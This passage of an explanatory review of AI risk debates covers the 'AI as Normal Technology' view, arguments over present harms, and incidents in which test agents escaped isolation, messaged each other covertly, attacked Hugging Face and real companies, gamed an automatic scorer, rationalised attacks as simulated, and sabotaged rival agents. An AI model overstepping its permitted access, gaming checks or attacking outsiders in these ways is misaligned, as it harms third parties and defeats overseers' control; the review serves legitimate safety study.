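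"AI as Normal Technology" gives a reason not to rely on the model to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for a sales campaign or a fraud. An email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites can stop the fraud without determining the sender's intent.

Several mediocre safeguards can be very effective together. If five of them each stop 80% of dangerous failures and work independently, only about 3 in 10,000 get through. But if they aren't independent, and one failure in a hundred defeats all five at once, perhaps because somebody switched them off to save time, about 1 in 100 gets through, over thirty times as many.

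Critch's account of competition suggests that companies will race to cut safety. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem, which regulators have solved in industries from steamboats to aviation. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, people know whom to blame, but researchers still dispute what harm a news feed does, and neither customers nor regulators forced social media companies to be careful. By that reasoning, a company whose AI agent breaks into a bank should soon face pressure to improve, but one that contributes a little to people's gradual loss of influence might never face any.

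On 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the incidents of summer 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. They now think it plausible that better agents will shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they want urgent action before anyone can be certain.

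The admission about testing matters most for the original argument. "AI as Normal Technology" argued in 2025 that the risks of AI arise mainly when it is deployed, which gave slow and cautious adopters a chance to catch bad systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so no customer had been able to reject them yet.

Kapoor and Narayanan still maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They concede that controlling stronger agents is an unsolved problem that will need new research and companies willing to use the results. By November, Kapoor and colleagues described alignment as one part of a broad set of defences.

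They also think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents misbehaved in public and covered their tracks poorly while they were still far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence for the hypothesis, because if the dangers came suddenly, there might have been no such warning. But an agent that hid well would not appear in the record, and the warnings help only if companies change what they do.

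### Why they would not plan around doomsday

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, and choose the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to get the probabilities. Insurers can work out the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules of the game. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no exact model, so experts' estimates rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

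Suppose a policy would halve the risk of a catastrophe and would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe itself. It is worth having if the probability p satisfies

½ × p > 1%,

that is, if p is above 2%. Serious people give figures well above and well below that, so the calculation mostly returns whatever guess went into it. If the policy might also raise the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think limits on access could, even the ½ is in doubt.

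But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the probability were low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by favoring policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. They would also avoid restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Astronomers could safely wait because measuring an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit. AI developers, however, learn what stronger systems do largely by building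 them, so waiting for better evidence is safe only if the continuity hypothesis holds.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against nonproliferation. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so the paper predicts that governments will need ever harsher measures to keep control. Relying on such measures also leaves society unprepared if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one. And if a few companies supply everyone, one flaw can affect everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows.

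Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, which they would build by strengthening whatever an attacker would have to get past, such as hospital computers or the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Their best precedent is software testing. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find security flaws at a scale no person could match. They argue that defenders gained more from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. They admit that there was a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

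Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open-weight models, partly so that defenders have good tools, but they acknowledge that this approach could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change the policy. Governments can restrict future releases, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Sensible people disagree about whether using many AI models is safer than using one, because the answer depends on whether failures spread. Suppose all companies use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing disastrously. If they split evenly among ten unrelated models, each with the same 1% chance, the yearly probability of at least one failure rises to almost 10%. But each failure now affects only a tenth of the companies, and a year in which all ten models fail is practically impossible, so ten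 models are much better than one if failures stay where they start. If a failure means that a system copies itself beyond recall, however, one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and using ten models is almost ten times as dangerous unless outside defences can contain the copies.

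## The case for putting present harms first

Some critics of planning around AI catastrophe think that even talking about it is harmful, because doing so draws attention away from people AI is already hurting and helps the companies responsible.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) made this case against the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on 31 March. The letter had annoyed them by citing their 2021 paper in its support. In that paper, they had called language models "stochastic parrots" because they thought the models produced likely sequences of words without understanding them.

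They named three harms that were already happening. Companies exploited workers and took other people's data to build products that enriched a few firms. Synthetic text and images spread prejudice and made reliable information harder to find. Power was becoming concentrated in very few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" made matters worse by shifting responsibility from the builders to the machines. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output.

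Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms, which was too strong. Its signatories had recommended watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, an idea Gebru and colleagues endorsed in the same statement. Their complaint about the letter's emphasis was fairer. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

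In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe some of the people AI has harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft. Three years later, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours over a stolen car, although the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both are Black, as are most people known to have suffered such false matches. The book also discusses apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and a system that helped the Israeli military choose targets in Gaza much faster. Their earlier Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, adds discrimination in housing and health care, and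 employers who lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's work.

Several of these harms don't involve language models. Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term and would rather ask what exactly somebody is automating, such as deciding bail, searching for a face or writing a text. This is useful advice for legislators, because a rule against arresting people based on a face match would have protected Williams, while a law about the most advanced models would not.

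### Three claims in one sentence

According to Bender and Hanna, talk of *p(doom)*, the probability that AI kills us all, is "a ruse" to keep people focused on "imaginary scenarios" and "too distracted to see the daily harms". They claim that the scenarios are false, that they draw attention away from present harm, and that people promote them out of self-interest.

None of these claims implies another. People can profit from talking about a danger that is real, and preparing for a future harm, even one forecast accurately, can take money from people who are being harmed today.

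These three claims also need different evidence. Whether the scenarios are false depends on what AI systems can do and how well defences work, not on the number of wrongful arrests. To show that the scenarios crowd out attention to present harms, critics need to know what legislators, journalists and funders would have done without the warnings. The charge of self-interest requires evidence about who gains from the warnings and whether people still give them when they stand to lose by it.

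Hanna and Bender's essay compares language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a random stock phrase, and denies that they can reason. The mathematical proofs of 2026 rule this out as a description of what models can do, whether or not models understand anything. According to Scroll.in's review of their book, Bender and Hanna also argue that fears of self-replicating AI and promises of paradise express the same religious faith in technology. That may describe some believers well, but it isn't evidence about whether an agent can install itself on a rented server.

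### Do the warnings crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

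One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

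The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. They changed as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
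| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if no headline had any effect, about three or four of the tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly significant. The fall in May just missed the threshold and did not reappear in the larger experiment in June. Throughout, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

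This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. But even if people take both dangers seriously, a parliamentary committee that spends an hour on one cannot spend that hour on the other. The control group read nothing, so the experiment did not test the effect of replacing a story about wrongful arrests with one about extinction, as a newspaper might. Participants also read only five headlines, far fewer than years of coverage would contain.

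A later study is consistent with the experiments, though it did not test distraction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They think campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

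The evidence about institutions is only indirect. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the argument into four supposed effects of the warnings: more investment in AI, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and legislators following them. They find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published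 the pause letter.

Their examples show that legislators kept working on present harms, but not that the warnings took no attention away from that work. Suppose a committee that used to hold 20 hearings a year on present harms now holds 21, plus nine on catastrophic risks. If the warnings created the extra interest in AI, they didn't reduce the number of hearings on present harms. But if the committee would otherwise have held 30 hearings on present harms, the warnings displaced nine of them.

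Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, look at money and staff instead. They report that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who became one of the four senators leading the US Senate's forums on AI in 2023. Bender and Hanna write that Senator Chuck Schumer opened one of those forums by asking everybody for their p(doom). So people worried about catastrophe did influence the agenda. But a donor who cares most about extinction might never have funded work on face recognition, in which case its spending on AI safety took no money away from that work.

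*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still calls the question contested. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result against an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Better evidence would come from tracking the same committees, newsrooms and grant-makers over time to see what they dropped when they took up catastrophic risk.

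### Who gains from the warnings?

Some critics say AI companies warn of danger out of self-interest. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release as an example of "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales technique that a former IBM engineer named in the 1970s. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) suspected that Amodei's call to slow the most advanced AI was a bid for favourable regulation, and wrote that the word "frontier" in it "functions like a moat", keeping rivals out.

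Anthropic had money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf was willing to grant that the concern is sincere, but concluded that the industry cannot police itself and that outside monitors need the backing of a government that can impose serious penalties. That argument gets stronger if the danger is real.

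A leaked draft of a federal AI safety law, which Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices, provides more concrete evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it wanted. Overriding state laws could well suit Anthropic. But Mowshowitz also considers the company's safety culture inadequate to the danger, so people can distrust its lobbying and still believe its warnings.

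Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the corporate explanation is plainly false, because the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and because telling the public that your product may kill everyone would be a very stupid way to sell it. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Others gave up their jobs to speak. Hinton left Google partly to criticise it freely, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone within the decade.

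Gebru and colleagues anticipated this point in 2023, arguing that academics enjoying an "AI summer" also depend largely on Silicon Valley's money. This may be true of many who answered the survey, but it explains less about people who resign. The survey shows that the worry is common outside the companies, though the worry could still be mistaken.

Companies may also profit from denying a danger. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy firms usually played risks down. As a senior executive at Meta, Nick Clegg also wanted attention on AI's current problems instead of speculative ones. Anyone who rejects a claim solely because it serves the speaker's interests would have to reject Clegg's as well.

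A company's self-interest affects how much its warning is worth as evidence. If the company would issue the warning whether or not the danger existed, people have to look at the underlying tests instead. That is difficult because the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. The people who know most about the latest systems therefore also have the most to gain, which is a good reason to let outsiders inspect those systems before release.

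In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei said that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised. He would rather hear that criticism than complaints about marketing. His remarks do not resolve the worry about regulation.

### Working on both

Several researchers think near-term and long-term concerns about AI belong together. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to separate them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms could make other disasters worse, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative case.

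Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation plots each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. Extinction might be rated as unlikely but enormous in impact, and discrimination as nearly certain but smaller. A chemical company, for example, deals with both this week's spill and the chance that its whole business will become unviable. It can reduce a risk, pass it to somebody else, stop the activity that causes it, or acknowledge and tolerate it for now.

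The grid would at least make people state their disagreement precisely, but it cannot settle where extinction belongs on it. A low probability is also not enough reason to dismiss extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse the exercise because they consider the choice of which risks to discuss political. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are the clearest example. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build human-level AI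 to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. On this view, the people building such AI use the language of safety to escape accountability, and anyone who fills in a grid with them is helping them.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything, including whether to stop AI research or speed it up. An idea's origins also don't show whether it is true. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), that nobody can engineer a system to be safe without defining what it is for. A bridge designer knows what loads to expect, but the developer of a general-purpose agent does not know how it will be used. Narrower systems would be easier to test for bias, and most would also be much worse at surviving on their own.

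Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously but still think that present and long-term priorities are "structurally at odds", because longtermists can make any present harm look negligible. Suppose a sum of money could either save 10,000 lives now or reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people alive today count, the second option saves 8,000 lives on average, so the first is better. If a quadrillion future people also count, the second saves a billion lives on average, and the 10,000 look negligible.

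But the same calculation shows that longtermism isn't always needed. If the money could reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 people alive today, on average. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Bender and Hanna, in a passage quoted by Eye magazine, would expect people worried about humanity's future to be working on decarbonisation. People who think AI is much more likely than climate change to cause extinction will disagree, even if they share all of Bender and Hanna's moral principles.

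Some policies would serve both sides, such as the independent audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI that Sætra and Danaher mention. The hardest conflict is over who may hold powerful models. Limits on access, meant to stop AI from spreading so far that it can't be recalled, would leave the technology with the few companies whose power Gebru and colleagues wanted to reduce. Publishing the weights would weaken those companies' control, but it would also give the models to people who make fake nude pictures of their classmates.

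## Does the behaviour of present models tell us about future ones?

How far governments should restrict access to powerful models depends on what later models will do, which nobody can test yet. The incidents of summer 2026 are the closest substitute for such tests, because AI agents attacked real organisations unrelated to their tasks. People who fear proliferation see these attacks as a small sample of what more capable systems would do, while sceptics see them as accidents in badly run tests.

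### Ability, tendency and opportunity

An AI system does harm of this kind only if it gets the chance, makes the attempt and succeeds:

P(harm) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given the opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt).

The second factor is the system's tendency, and the third is its ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tries to measure both. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts ordinary tests of what models can do with tests of whether they will misbehave when they have the opportunity.

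Ability nearly always carries over to later models. Developers rarely release a successor that is worse at programming, so later models should be able to do at least what present ones can. Further training may strengthen a bad tendency or remove it. Opportunity depends mostly on what people let an agent access and how closely they watch it.

A present model's behaviour is evidence about later models to the extent that the cause of that behaviour persists. If an agent attacks a stranger's computer because of a badly worded instruction in one test, the attack is poor evidence about anything else. If it attacks because every company rewards agents for finishing tasks by almost any means, later agents will probably do the same more skilfully. When researchers tell a model to copy itself, the test can measure its ability to do so but not its tendency, because the instruction prompted the attempt.

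### The incidents

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and OpenAI did not pay them. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. In under a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

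ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in.

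Amodei was struck that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, which meant risking a passing score. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task to collect information for the others, and "recruiter" agents looked for volunteers with little of their budget left.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved were running the prototype. The rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI says the agents acted as they did because they were trying to complete security tests. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

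OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The testers had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, but had given them access by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

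In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems (*Incident Report*). The testers had deliberately given agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

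Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from a tenth to a third. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ so much partly because AISI gave its agents an open connection, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have obtained one, whether or not it found the connection or had any reason to look. Neither rate measures what agents do in ordinary work.

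### Negligence, training and recklessness

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Ortutay that the Hugging Face attack was an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, complained to Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic's were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI connected its agents on purpose. In all three cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents.

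Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why they used it as they did, so the incidents are also evidence about the agents themselves. Better isolation would have prevented all these incidents. But people buy agents to work with access to email, payment accounts and the web, so companies cannot rely on isolation alone once the tests are over.

Anthropic has a better argument for not generalising from these tests. People had told the models to break into something, and the company considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives such an instruction and its products have safeguards that the tests lacked.

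Vishal Misra's remark that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" may well be right if it means that they did what training had rewarded. Misra told Ortutay that the agents communicated because they had been "rewarded for communicating with each other", and a researcher mentioned to Wijk and colleagues that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The three investigators could not check whether this explained the message board, because their agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The remark is wrong if it means that the agents did what OpenAI wanted, because their instructions told them to use only one specified weakness in each target.

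Misra's explanation still gives reason to worry about later models. Developers will train them by similar methods, so an unintended habit that comes from training is likely to persist. He is right that we don't need to assume malice. But if training can produce agents that attack strangers without anyone intending it, stronger agents may do so too unless somebody changes the training.

Some researchers told Ortutay that the phrase "rogue AI" wrongly attributes human qualities to agents that were trying to carry out people's instructions. Anthropic's findings partly support this view. In its four incidents, it found no coordination between agents, no attempts to avoid oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. But it still called the models' behaviour misaligned, and described it as reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could hurt somebody. A reckless agent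 that takes a company's customer data does the company as much harm as an agent that takes the same data for goals of its own.

Recklessness explains how a system could act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, but not why copies would keep spreading afterwards, because most tasks end. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had finished and the attack had failed to reveal much about the scorer. An agent that copies itself only to pass a test has no reason to continue after passing, or to harm people who are not in its way. Open-ended tasks are more worrying, since an agent told to keep a business profitable can always use more money or computing power.

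### Replaying the attack

Anthropic at first gave a more charitable explanation of what the models did. In July it argued that they had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, "arguably reasonably", because their instructions said they had no internet access. It considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. If that explanation was right, a model that knew its target was real would stop.

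Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this on AISI's own incident. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model occasionally replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

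Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But with about four additions, it more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs.

These results count against the idea that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. If it attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, evidence that changed its answers should also have changed its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that no human ran the project, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. All 15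 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so weak reasoning ability does not explain them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model complete the task, but they had no access to the training process and say their evidence is indirect.

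Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. The setting was also simulated, as it would have to be in any responsible replay, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. And people would normally put an order not to attack in the model's instructions, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

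To test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, the same team put eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a specified target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
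|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |

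GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 did not attack mainly because it identified no practical way to do so, so a more capable model with the same tendency might well have gone ahead. The attack rates alone make the two models look equally safe. Years without an incident can mislead in the same way, since models may have the tendency to attack before they have the ability.

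The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for later Claude models. This may be good news, but the later models were also much more likely to recognise that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or only better at spotting tests. Even if the result is taken at face value, no attacks in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a company that launched 10,000 agents on similar exercises could expect about a hundred attacks.

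GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack a real target, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still count the attacks, because attacking broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the target existed. They also point out that models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are not. OpenAI had found such claims in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work.

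Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incidents and in September withdrew its first explanation. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although in this case unambiguous evidence did make it stop. Several times, the model had responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same signs without the preceding hours of work, were much more likely to take the signs as evidence that the system was real. Something about being deep in the task seems to have biased how the model interpreted them.

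Other models responded differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Recklessness in one model therefore does not prove that every model is reckless in the same way or to the same degree. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. AISI found a much lower rate for the same two newer models, which shows that these rates depend strongly on the scenario.

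### A fight over a programming job

All these experiments began with an order to break into something, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a conflict that started with ordinary office work. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

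Researchers consistently saw what they call a "turf war". Agents from every model they tested soon treated the others as deliberate saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return. The agents locked each other out of the machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. Anthropic says the agents attacked each other with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

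The malware copied itself, but Anthropic doesn't describe any model doing so. It also doesn't report how many runs involved self-copying malware. Its figures cover how the conflicts between agents ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked out the others and then relented. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force or never ended.

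The researchers designed the conflict so that no agent could do its job without undoing another's, and they gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often such fights would happen in real offices. Anthropic says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment, but does not say how common that behaviour is. The study does show that agents can become aggressive without being told to attack. It also does not support a simple trend of more capable models behaving worse. Mythos 5, which had the worst record in AISI's exercises, was the best of these models at making peace.

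The same study also found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, which affects how dangerous it is for one system to get loose. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. If a thousand agents each have a 0.1% chance of joining an attack and decide independently, one will join on average, and somebody can probably deal with it. If they all make the same decision, there is a 99.9% chance that none joins and a 0.1% chance that all thousand do. The average is the same, but the second case is far more dangerous. The rush to join the attack on Hugging Face looked more like the second case, though those agents could also read each other's messages.

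### Lessons from the apes

In the 1970s, psychologists teaching sign language to apes thought they were close to a major discovery. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her admirers took this for a new compound noun, but she may only have been naming two things she could see. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but after studying the videotapes he concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

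Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, was repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. Researchers were too ready to attribute human traits to the system, relied too much on striking anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a theory precise enough to be proved wrong. The paper recommends standard experimental practices, such as stating a hypothesis in advance and running a control condition. For example, if a model lies when it has something to gain, researchers should check how often it says the same false thing when it has nothing to gain.

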